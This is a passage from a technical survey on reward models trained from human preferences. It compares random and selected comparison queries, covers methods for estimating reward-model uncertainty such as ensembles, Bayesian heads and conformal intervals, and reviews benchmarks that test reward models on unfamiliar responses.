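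The researchers suggest that selection may protect fragile models from collapse, with Gemma-2B on harmlessness as the clearest case. But one collapse of 28 points and two ordinary runs would produce the reported mean of −9.55 and standard deviation of 15.90 over three seeds. Capability fell by more than 9 points on average in six combinations with random choice and three with selection. All three of selection's collapses were on UltraFeedback, where random choice also had three. These counts hint at a benefit, but they rest on very few runs.

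These failures would not have been visible from win rates alone. In one example, Gemma-2B's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate with the Beaver judge rose above 70%.

Selection was also slower, with each cycle of querying and updating taking 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. A developer would use most of their compute to choose pairs that were no better on average than random ones.

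### A fixed pool from thirty models

The results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* are much more favorable to selected queries. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer about 60,000 prompts. Each selection rule chooses one pair of responses per prompt, and a large language model scores the responses from 1 to 5 to decide which is better. The researchers then use each rule's pairs to train a reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization.

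| How the rule chooses a pair | Quality gap in the pair | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two Thompson samples of the best response (DTS) | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Sampled best against sampled worst (DRTS) | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible lead (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
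| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The policy gain is the average improvement on four benchmarks, and the reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick the better response. The two established rules, InfoMax and DTS, produced worse policies than random choice. DTS found good responses but paired them with others nearly as good, which left the policy little to learn from.

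The two rules that select pairs with large gaps did far better. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset.

The policy result replicated when the researchers reran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five seeds, with average gains of +0.114 and +0.101 and a standard deviation of 0.006. The average reward-model gains fell to +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as for random choice, so tuning and luck may explain part of the original lead. However, DeltaUCB beat random choice by 0.023 to 0.039 on three other sets of prompts, so a small real gain is plausible.

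Switching the training algorithm to SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimization, while keeping random pairs helped more than switching from random pairs to DRTS under the original algorithm. With SimPO, random pairs gave a policy gain of +0.166 and DRTS pairs gave +0.181, about one standard deviation apart.

The selection rules also relied on an existing reward model, which a developer starting from scratch wouldn't have. They estimated scores with small networks on top of that model, and the labeling budget doesn't include the comparisons used to train it.

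### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight selection methods for training reward models, using two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two forms of optimal design, applied to the features just before the final layer, gave the best and most stable results.

Shen and colleagues also found that allowing comparisons across prompts made labeling significantly more efficient, possibly in part because there are more pairs to choose from. A thousand prompts with two responses each offer 1,000 pairs within prompts but about 2 million pairs overall. Tests of a selection rule that uses this larger pool should also draw the random pairs from it, so that any benefit of the extra candidates isn't attributed to the rule.

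*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues against choosing pairs by the width of their uncertainty range alone, because a wide range doesn't matter if all of it favors the same response. Its greedy rule subtracts the estimated score difference from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result.

Suppose there are 100 unrelated score differences, 99 of size 1 and one of size 0.1. The width rule spreads its queries almost evenly, much as random choice would. To get every preference right, it needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while the greedy rule stops querying settled pairs and needs on the order of 200. Most of this reduction comes from the 0.1 difference, though, and getting that preference wrong would lose only 0.1 points.

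The researchers tested the greedy rule on the Anthropic HH dataset, training only the scoring layer. Across 50 runs, reward models trained on its queries predicted held-out preferences better than those trained on queries chosen at random or by four other rules. The researchers also used each reward model to choose among eight new responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. When two larger reward models were used to evaluate these choices, the greedy rule did better than every alternative under both models and at all three label budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero.

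Querying only the pairs that the reward model scores as nearly equal can work worse than choosing pairs at random. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, this method concentrated on the hard pairs, which all shared one direction in feature space. The model learned too little about the other directions, and the method performed worse than every other method, including random choice.

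### Why the results disagree

The biggest difference is probably the variety of the candidates. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* selects for large score gaps, as DRTS and DeltaUCB do, but its candidates all come from a single policy. Responses from one policy tend to resemble each other, so even the largest gap may be small.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* has more direct evidence on variety. DRTS gave an average policy gain of +0.112 with all 30 models in the pool, +0.017 with only the 15 largest, and +0.073 with only the 15 smallest. A pool of the five largest and five smallest gave +0.090. The researchers didn't repeat random choice in each pool, so these figures show that variety helps DRTS but not how much of its lead over random choice depends on variety.

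Variety among the responses to a prompt matters too. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generated several responses to each prompt, used an existing reward model to predict every pairwise preference, and measured the variance of those predictions. If all the responses are about equally good, every prediction is near 50% and the variance is near zero.

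They prove that the size of a prompt's training update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to one-eighth halves the limit. In their experiments, high-variance prompts gave better policies than random ones, and training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts beat training on all of them. The theorem explains why low-variance prompts contribute little to training, but it doesn't guarantee that large updates are useful.

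The results also depend on whether the developer trains a policy or a reward model. Direct preference optimization seems to benefit from a clear contrast between a good and a bad response. A reward model needs more varied comparisons because it has to learn how each of many features affects quality. DeltaQwen, which always pairs the same two models, produced the best policy in the table and by far the worst reward model.

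The size of the gain also depends on the metric. DRTS beat random choice by 0.182 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers, but by an average of 0.047 on the other three policy benchmarks.

### When selection is worth its cost

Current evidence favors choosing queries at random when one policy generates fresh responses and a language model judges them. The selection rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* didn't reliably reduce the number of labels needed, so it wouldn't be worth using even if labels were expensive.

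Selecting from a varied pool takes more compute because the developer must generate more responses per prompt. Generating all the responses for *ActiveUltraFeedback* took about 600 GPU-hours, and running the selection loop took 32. If 10,000 selected pairs can replace 60,000 random ones, the developer needs 30 responses for each of 10,000 prompts instead of two for each of 60,000. Including selection, that adds about 65 GPU-hours and saves 50,000 labels. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, selection would pay for itself if a label cost more than about half a cent. Human labels cost far more than that, but labels from a small language model may not.

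The savings from selecting queries may not carry over to another project, so a developer paying for human labels should spend a small part of the budget on a trial that compares selected queries with random ones. The trial should train the same kind of model the project will eventually use, since a selection rule that works for policies may fail for reward models.

None of these language-model studies measured accuracy outside the covered region separately. They averaged over all their held-out pairs, benchmark questions or new responses, well covered or not. The test with eight new responses per prompt came closest, because a different model had written the responses. RewardBench 2 also uses prompts and responses from outside the training pool, but doesn't sort them by how well the training comparisons cover them.

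Average accuracy can hide the benefit that the theory predicts. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the model trained on randomly chosen comparisons is off by 9.2 points on the rare prompt but still ranks the responses correctly on 99.99% of prompts. A better test would sort held-out pairs by their width under the randomly chosen comparisons, then compare the two methods on the widest pairs. Selection could make a large difference on those pairs even if it didn't change the average.

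## Estimating uncertainty about behavior no rater has judged

Most behavior stays unjudged, however well a developer chooses queries. The developer needs to estimate how far off the reward model's scores could be, whether the estimate is used to choose more queries, discard doubtful scores or penalize them during training. Most methods base this estimate on the disagreement among several reward models that fit the same comparisons.

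### Missing data and rater noise

A single reward model gives a probability that looks like a measure of uncertainty. If two responses' scores differ by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 52% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring one. Some methods treat such a small gap as a sign of the model's uncertainty about which response is better.

A small gap between two scores can occur because raters judged many similar pairs and split evenly, in which case more comparisons would not change it. It can also occur because raters judged no similar pairs and the scores happen to be close. Large gaps are no more reliable, as the 6-point lead of the unjudged 900-word answer shows.

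Separating the two causes takes several plausible score functions. Let p be the probability that one of them gives to the first response winning, and p̄ the average of p over all of them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, splits the variance of the rater's choice into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p across score functions + average of p(1 − p).

The variance in a rater's predicted choice between two behaviors is the sum of epistemic uncertainty, which is disagreement among plausible reward functions, and rater noise. Information gain uses a similar separation, measured in bits. If half of the reward functions predict a 90% chance that the rater prefers the first behavior and half predict 10%, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic. A single reward model gives only the total.

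Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that rater noise in comparisons of summaries varied a lot from pair to pair and often outweighed the epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that this is why querying the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% did no better than querying at random, since raters are often least consistent on those pairs.

### Ensembles of heads or adapters

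The ensemble that needs the least compute keeps one pretrained language model fixed and trains several small networks, called heads, on its features, each starting from different random weights. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads and penalizes each for moving far from its starting weights, which keeps the heads from becoming too alike. The ensemble uses the average of the heads' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

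Suppose an ensemble of five scores two responses to the same prompt, one of a familiar kind and one unlike anything in the data.

| Response | Scores from the five members | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.9, 0.4, 1.8, 3.6, 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.27 |

The developer would choose the unfamiliar response based on the mean score. But its lead of 1.0 has a spread of 1.3 across the members, and the second member scores the familiar response higher. The chance that a rater picks the unfamiliar response, averaged over the members, is 68%. Only about a fifth of the variance in the rater's choice is epistemic, even though the members disagree widely about the score.

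The spread is also a rough estimate when it is calculated from only five scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, a measured spread of 1.27 is compatible with a true spread from about 0.8 to 3.7. Reducing the error in the variance to 20% would take 51 members.

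Heads on a fixed language model share its features, so they can differ only in how they use them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds small trainable matrices throughout the language model, which lets each member of a LoRA ensemble adjust the features too, though this takes more compute. *RewardUQ* uses a LoRA ensemble with eight members.

### A Bayesian linear head

The second approach trains one scoring layer and calculates how much its weights could vary without fitting the comparisons much worse:

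1. Fix the language model's features z, and score each response by the weighted sum θ′z.
2. Before seeing any data, assume that the weights θ follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/λ.
3. Find the weights that are most probable given the comparisons.
4. Measure how sharply the probability falls off around those weights, and approximate the whole distribution by a normal one with the same curvature. This step is the Laplace approximation.

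The curvature is a matrix H, which adds up contributions from all the comparisons:

H = the sum of p(1 − p)xx′ + λI,

where x is a comparison's feature difference and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about the score difference of a new pair with feature difference x is then √(x′H⁻¹x).

To save computation, *RewardUQ* replaces every p(1 − p) with 1. H is then nΣ + λI, where Σ is the covariance of the n feature differences. When λ is small, the uncertainty is the width of the pair divided by √n. The Bayesian linear head therefore calculates the same quantity that measures coverage, using the same fixed features, and misses any differences those features don't capture.

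*RewardUQ* calculates the uncertainty of each response separately and adds the two to get a range for the pair. This can greatly exaggerate the uncertainty. In the four-answer example, ignoring λ, a1 and a2 each have an uncertainty of about 1.0, for a total of 2.0. But the uncertainty about their score difference is only 0.1, because the poorly determined value of jargon cancels. Developers can avoid this by calculating uncertainty directly from the feature difference or, in an ensemble, by taking each member's score difference before calculating the spread.

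The formula for H also treats all raters as equally consistent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives confidence intervals for learned scores when raters differ. The variance used in these intervals has an extra term because the developer must estimate the differences between raters from the same comparisons as the scores. The intervals are asymptotic, so they are accurate only with plenty of data.

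### Dropout and predicted variances

Developers usually use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, only during training. They can also leave it on afterwards, score the same response many times, and use the spread of the scores to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* does this for a policy trained by direct preference optimization, using the score implied by the policy's probabilities. It applies 20 random dropout patterns just before the output layer.

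This method needs only one trained model. But the spread depends on how much of the network the developer switches off, and only loosely on the amount of data. With a linear scoring layer, for example, a thousand more comparisons that confirm the current weights would leave the spread unchanged, while H would grow and the Bayesian head's uncertainty would shrink.

Other reward models predict a variance along with each score. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a head that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They fit it to ratings by maximum likelihood, so the best fit has a large standard deviation for the kinds of responses whose ratings vary widely.

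That standard deviation measures rater noise. For behavior far from the training data, the model extrapolates the standard deviation just as it does the score, and training doesn't require it to be large there. Lou and colleagues therefore also trained an ensemble of three such models and used the largest gap between their scores to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Both uncertainty measures were higher on numerical calculations, which Lou and colleagues used as a stand-in for unfamiliar data because language models were known to be weak at them. Accuracy on held-out prompts also rose when they discarded the more uncertain scores. Arithmetic is a convenient test, but a policy under optimization is more likely to drift toward long or formulaic answers than toward arithmetic.

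### Offsets that look like disagreement

Comparisons within prompts don't determine the offset added to all of a prompt's scores, so each member of an ensemble can learn a different one. Suppose the five members above add 0, 3, −2, 1 and −1 to all their scores for the prompt. Their scores for the familiar response become 1.0, 4.1, −1.1, 2.0 and 0.0, and the spread rises from 0.07 to 1.99. The familiar response now appears more uncertain than the unfamiliar one did, although no member's prediction for any comparison has changed.

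Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, correct for this by adding a small penalty to the training loss,

η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²,

which pulls the two scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the penalty for its ensembles and calls it a crucial step that is often overlooked. Even so, when it searched for the best settings of its head ensembles, the winning setting for three of the ten language models had no such penalty. In all three cases the heads were penalized for moving away from their starting weights, which may have kept the offsets small as well.

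The penalty acts only on training pairs, so members' scores can still be offset from one another on new prompts. Subtracting each member's score for a common reference response removes these offsets completely, but it also removes information in them that can help select responses across prompts.

The spread of raw scores is hard to interpret because reward models can score an answer differently even when they agree on how answers compare. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may come from constant offsets between the models, unless the researchers centered the scores first.

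### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* compared head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, then evaluated them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. They used general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with up to 8 billion parameters that another team had already trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs. They tested LoRA ensembles and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods require.

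Each method gives every response a range of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. The main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. With a for accuracy, and C and W for the shares of all pairs that are confidently correct and confidently wrong,

ranking score = C/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W/((1 − a) + 0.2a).

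A method that is 80% accurate, with 50% of pairs confidently correct and 5% confidently wrong, scores 0.46. It would score 0.40 if it were confident about everything, so its uncertainty estimates raise its score. But a method that is 90% accurate and confident about everything scores 0.62. A method with a more accurate reward model can therefore outrank one with better uncertainty estimates.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. In many cases, the starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the features fixed did much better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model. When they started from a general model, they fell behind LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from general models, could have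 done better with a different starting model.

However, the Bayesian head counts only the comparisons used to train its final layer. The 26 million earlier pairs shaped the features, but H does not record which behaviors those pairs covered.

The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and their few confident predictions were slightly overconfident. The head ensemble's ranges also became much less reliable on the largest general model.

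A separate metric measures whether the ranges of predicted probabilities contain the observed frequencies. Most methods had errors below 0.04, but the metric penalizes only ranges that are too narrow, so a method that gave every pair a range from 0% to 100% would have zero error.

All these results concern benchmark pairs. *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to assess the quality of the estimates separately from the complications of training a policy. The ranking of methods could change on responses that a policy has learned to produce because they score well.

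### Members that agree and are wrong

Disagreement among ensemble members reveals an error only if the members make different errors. Gleave and Irving measured how often that holds for language models. They made copies of one pretrained model, gave each a new final layer, and trained each on a random half of the comparisons. They simulated the rater with a reward model trained on the full dataset so that they would know the true choice probabilities.

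The correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36, the best result, with 42. Even then, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated: summaries with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models.

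Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, with up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, in five groups of five that shared the same pretraining.

The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary held-out pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked its highest-scoring response out of 16, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. A model's pick also received much lower scores from models with different pretraining than from models with the same pretraining. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning therefore misses a large part of the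 uncertainty.

The ensembles with varied pretraining also gave better results. When the largest reward models chose among several summaries, the chosen one beat a summary from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have made some of the same errors. The ensembles also did better when judged by a separate language model with no access to that data, but its ratings showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning than the first judge's.

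Even varied pretraining left errors that every ensemble member shared. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data contained lists, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favor them. After reinforcement learning, policies trained against the ensemble, or against any one of three of its five members, used lists in about half of their responses. Training against the ensemble also doubled the length of summaries, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the goal was factual accuracy, training against any member produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, and ensembles helped little.

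Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble have learned from answers of up to 300 words to add 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03 points per hundred words. Their estimates of the 900-word answer's lead over a 300-word one range from 5.8 to 6.2, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The estimates are close because every model extends the same linear trend, which is also why the standard error computed from a single length feature was small. If raters would find the long answer padded and prefer the shorter one, the true lead is negative, and the ensemble is off by more than 40 times its standard deviation.

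Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation, citing earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two choices but underestimate it far from the training data. Dropout can fail in the same way. A Bayesian linear head does better in one respect, because its uncertainty grows with the size of the feature difference. But if the language model gives a strange response features similar to those of ordinary responses, the head's uncertainty will be no higher than usual.

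A large spread in the ensemble members' centered scores is good evidence that the comparisons don't determine a score, but a small spread is much weaker evidence that the score is right, because the members can share training data, architecture and rater biases. A developer can make the members more varied by starting from unrelated language models, but a bias in the raters' choices would remain in all of them.

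### Calibrated probabilities

Calibration is easier to check than epistemic uncertainty, because the check needs only predictions and recorded choices. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups pairs by predicted probability and averages the gap between each group's average prediction and its observed frequency, weighted by group size.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration error for reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect. Accuracy can't fully determine calibration, because doubling every score raises a predicted probability of 73% to 88% without changing the ranking. The relationship was weaker for mathematics and precise instructions than for safety. This may be because a small slip can make a mathematical answer wrong, so confidence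 is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

Hahami and colleagues blame part of the problem on training labels. A single recorded choice usually looks the same whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer a response. They recommend collecting degrees of confidence and training with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probability. A model could also train on such labels with the logarithmic loss, so collecting them probably matters more than changing the loss.

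A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still make severe errors on behavior its training comparisons don't cover. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, and the reward model is perfectly calibrated on 990 of them. On the other ten, which are outside the covered region, it gives a 99% probability to the wrong response. The expected calibration error is only about 0.01. If optimization makes responses like those in the ten pairs common, the reward model will be badly calibrated on what the policy produces.

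### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns any model's outputs into intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to reward models trained on ratings:

1. Train the reward model to predict a ladder of quantiles for each response, such as the ratings below which 10%, 20% and 30% of its possible ratings would fall.
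2. For each response in a held-out calibration set, find how many adjacent steps of the ladder it takes to include the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of that many steps.
3. Choose a number of steps large enough for 90% of the calibration set. With 999 responses, this is the 900th smallest number.
4. Use that many steps for every new response. The width of the resulting interval is the uncertainty.

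The interval contains a new response's rating with at least 90% probability, however poor the reward model is. The proof requires only that the new response and the calibration responses be exchangeable, which holds if they are random draws from the same source. The 90% is an average over responses, so the guarantee could hold even if the intervals missed every rating for an uncommon type of response that made up a tenth of the total. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it assumes that the predicted quantiles become accurate as data accumulates.

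Tests of the method on three datasets kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. On UltraFeedback, the mean squared error on that half was 0.38, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary ensemble's most certain half and 1.48 for a random half scored by a basic model. Each method also made its own predictions, so these differences reflect better scores as well as better uncertainty estimates. The intervals also combine rater noise with uncertainty from missing data, so a response can have a wide interval simply because people disagree about it.

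The test responses came from the same datasets as the calibration responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during optimization may make the intervals less reliable, and they leave a broader evaluation of online training to future work.

*C-GRPO* (2026) limits how far coverage can fall when the distribution changes. The drop is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The researchers calibrated intervals on grade-school mathematics problems with a target coverage of 88%, then tested them in other domains. Coverage stayed above the resulting lower limit in every domain, even on graduate-level science questions.

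Optimization is a harsher test than a change of subject. For best-of-n, one can calculate the distance exactly if no two responses tie:

d = u − uⁿ, where u = n^(−1/(n − 1)).

| Responses drawn | Distance d | Guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 16 | 0.78 | 12% |

The coverage guarantee is nearly gone after 16 draws, a mild amount of optimization. Actual coverage would usually be higher than the guarantee, but it could still be low. If intervals fail for a tenth of responses, and those are also the highest-scoring tenth, the top response in a batch of 16 will have a failed interval 81% of the time. Intervals do tend to fail more often for high-scoring responses, because overestimating a response raises its score.

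A developer who knows how the distribution has changed can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration responses that have become more common. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the required probabilities are usually intractable for sequences. Language models are an exception, because they generate text one token at a time and assign each token a probability.

Even with exact weights, the calibration set must contain the behavior in question. In the 900-word answer example, the reference policy writes the long answer about once in 400 responses, but at β = 0.5 the optimized policy writes almost nothing else. A calibration set of 1,000 responses from the reference policy would contain two or three long answers on average and would have an 8% chance of containing none. Nearly all the weight would fall on those few ratings, so the interval would be of little use until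 raters had judged more long answers.

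## Testing reward models on behavior outside their comparisons

The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong score, so developers can't rely on uncertainty estimates alone to decide where to trust a reward model. They also need to test it on behavior unlike its training pairs, checking its scores against another source of judgments about which response is better. Researchers have built tests that depart from the training data to varying degrees, from new prompts of a familiar kind to deliberate searches for errors.

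Several of these tests report Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings of the same items agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, two rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs the same way, so a τ of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of pairs.

### New prompts and new responses

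A reward model may have to score an answer to a prompt that no rater saw, an answer from a language model whose writing no rater saw, or both. In 2023, Will LeVine and colleagues found that reward models were more sensitive to shifts in the responses than to shifts in the prompts. Hong, Lee and colleagues tested reward models separately on unseen prompts and on responses from unseen language models in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025).

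They trained reward models on one pair of responses for each of 51,200 UltraFeedback prompts. The responses came from 17 language models, and an existing reward model called ArmoRM decided which response in each pair was better. For the tests, they held out other prompts and generated new responses with four language models from outside the original 17. Converting their values of τ into the share of pairs in the right order gives:

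| Reward model | Familiar prompts and writers | New prompts | New writers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 81% | 81% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 84% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 85% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 85% | 85% | 80% | 79% |

New prompts barely changed the reward models' accuracy, but responses from new language models lowered it by about four to six points. Hong and colleagues conclude that developers should collect responses from many language models.

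The new responses may also have been harder to rank. The original 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems, so many training pairs had a large quality gap. The four new models had only 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and their responses were probably closer in quality. A reward model trained on responses from those four models would show how much of the drop comes from harder pairs, but the experiment didn't include one.

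Hong and colleagues trace the errors to the size of the network's internal states. A reward model's score is

score = length of the weight vector × length of the hidden state × cosine of the angle between them,

where the hidden state is the language model's final internal state. The weight vector's length stayed near 1, so training widened the score gaps partly by making the hidden states longer and more varied in length. On unfamiliar responses the lengths fell in a different range, which can move a score for reasons that have nothing to do with quality.

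To counter this, they penalized the squared average score of each training batch. The penalty made the lengths much more consistent but improved the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by only about one point when prompts and writers were both new. Variation in length therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop.

### Rewrites that should change nothing

Developers can also test a reward model without collecting new judgments. They take a pair whose better response is known, rewrite it in a way that shouldn't affect which response is better, and check whether the reward model still ranks the two correctly.

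In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench. Some were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitated ordinary noise, such as typos and paraphrases, or applied only to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. Wu et al. tested ten of the best reward models on RewardBench, and accuracy fell substantially across models of every type and size, in many cases to below 50%. Random errors would leave accuracy near 50%, so a lower figure means that the scores depended on something negatively correlated with quality.

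The mathematics pairs in RewardBench show how this can happen. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. For such a model, the ranking of at least a fifth of the pairs had depended on the format.

The changes also altered the models' ranking. Seven of the ten were conventional reward models that output a score, and the one of these with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

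Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an extra penalty,

α × (score of a response − score of its paraphrase)²,

and compared it with one trained in the standard way:

| Category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, rewritten pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
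| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty used only paraphrases, but it also helped with very different changes. The model trained with it did better than the standard model on rewritten pairs in every category except safety, but worse on the original pairs in all four. A developer who looked only at the original benchmark would have chosen the standard model. In this case, the rewritten pairs were a better guide to how the models performed in use. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, or its picks were used for fine-tuning, a language-model judge usually preferred the results from the model with the penalty, in up to 59% of cases.

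Not every rewrite is neutral. One of the harshest adds the comment "bad" to each line of the better program and "good" to each line of the worse one, which might also mislead a person reading quickly. The reported drops in accuracy can also understate how many rankings changed, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. If a rewrite turned 10% of pairs from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only 4 points, although 16% of the rankings had changed. The test checks consistency, so a reward model that overrates a bad response in every wording passes it.

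### Unfamiliar preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) changes the standard of quality, which rewriting a pair leaves the same. Most preference data reflects one general idea of a good answer, so it contains little information about a reader who wants something else.

Each of the 1,097 test items has four responses to one request, written in styles that differ clearly in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then writes four prompts that are more specific than the request, each meant to make a different response the best one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 12 per item.

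Every response is the right choice for one of the four prompts, so a reward model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would choose correctly exactly 25% of the time. The best of 24 models reached 49.27%. In head-to-head comparisons, where the same baseline is 50%, the best result was 69.97%. If errors at that rate were independent, the right response would outscore all three others only 34% of the time. The actual figure is higher, so the errors must be concentrated on some of the prompts.

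Scores implied by a policy were less accurate than those of a separate reward model. For Tülu 3, the reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the policy trained by direct preference optimization. One language model that rated responses one at a time picked the right one only 20% of the time. Its low score may be because the metric counts ties as failures, and ratings made this way often tie.

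These results show that reward models adjust only partly to what a prompt requests. They are weaker evidence about what people want, because language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking. The researchers inspected a random fifth of the items by hand. Someone who asks for a precise legal definition might still prefer a friendlier answer than the one marked correct in the benchmark.

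### Scoring every one-word answer

All these tests use a sample of responses, so they can miss rare ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided sampling by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model treats as a unit. The paper tested ten open reward models. Those built on Gemma have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Llama 3 have about 128,000.

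In the smallest model, the top of the ranking looks sensible, with several versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The bottom is mostly slurs and words for violent crime, but it also includes "pathologist", which scored about the same as "killers". An ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to include "pathologist" as an answer.

Christian and colleagues then asked for the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, so the new ranking was not simply the old one reversed. Low scores on both are reasonable for fragments of computer code, which answer neither question. Most models also gave higher scores to more common words, which is harder to defend. After the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was, this pattern remained in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

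To compare the models with people, they used a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items, from sliced bread to freedom of the press. The average τ between the volunteers' ranking and a reward model's was 0.29, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs, so they differed from the volunteers in many of the same ways.

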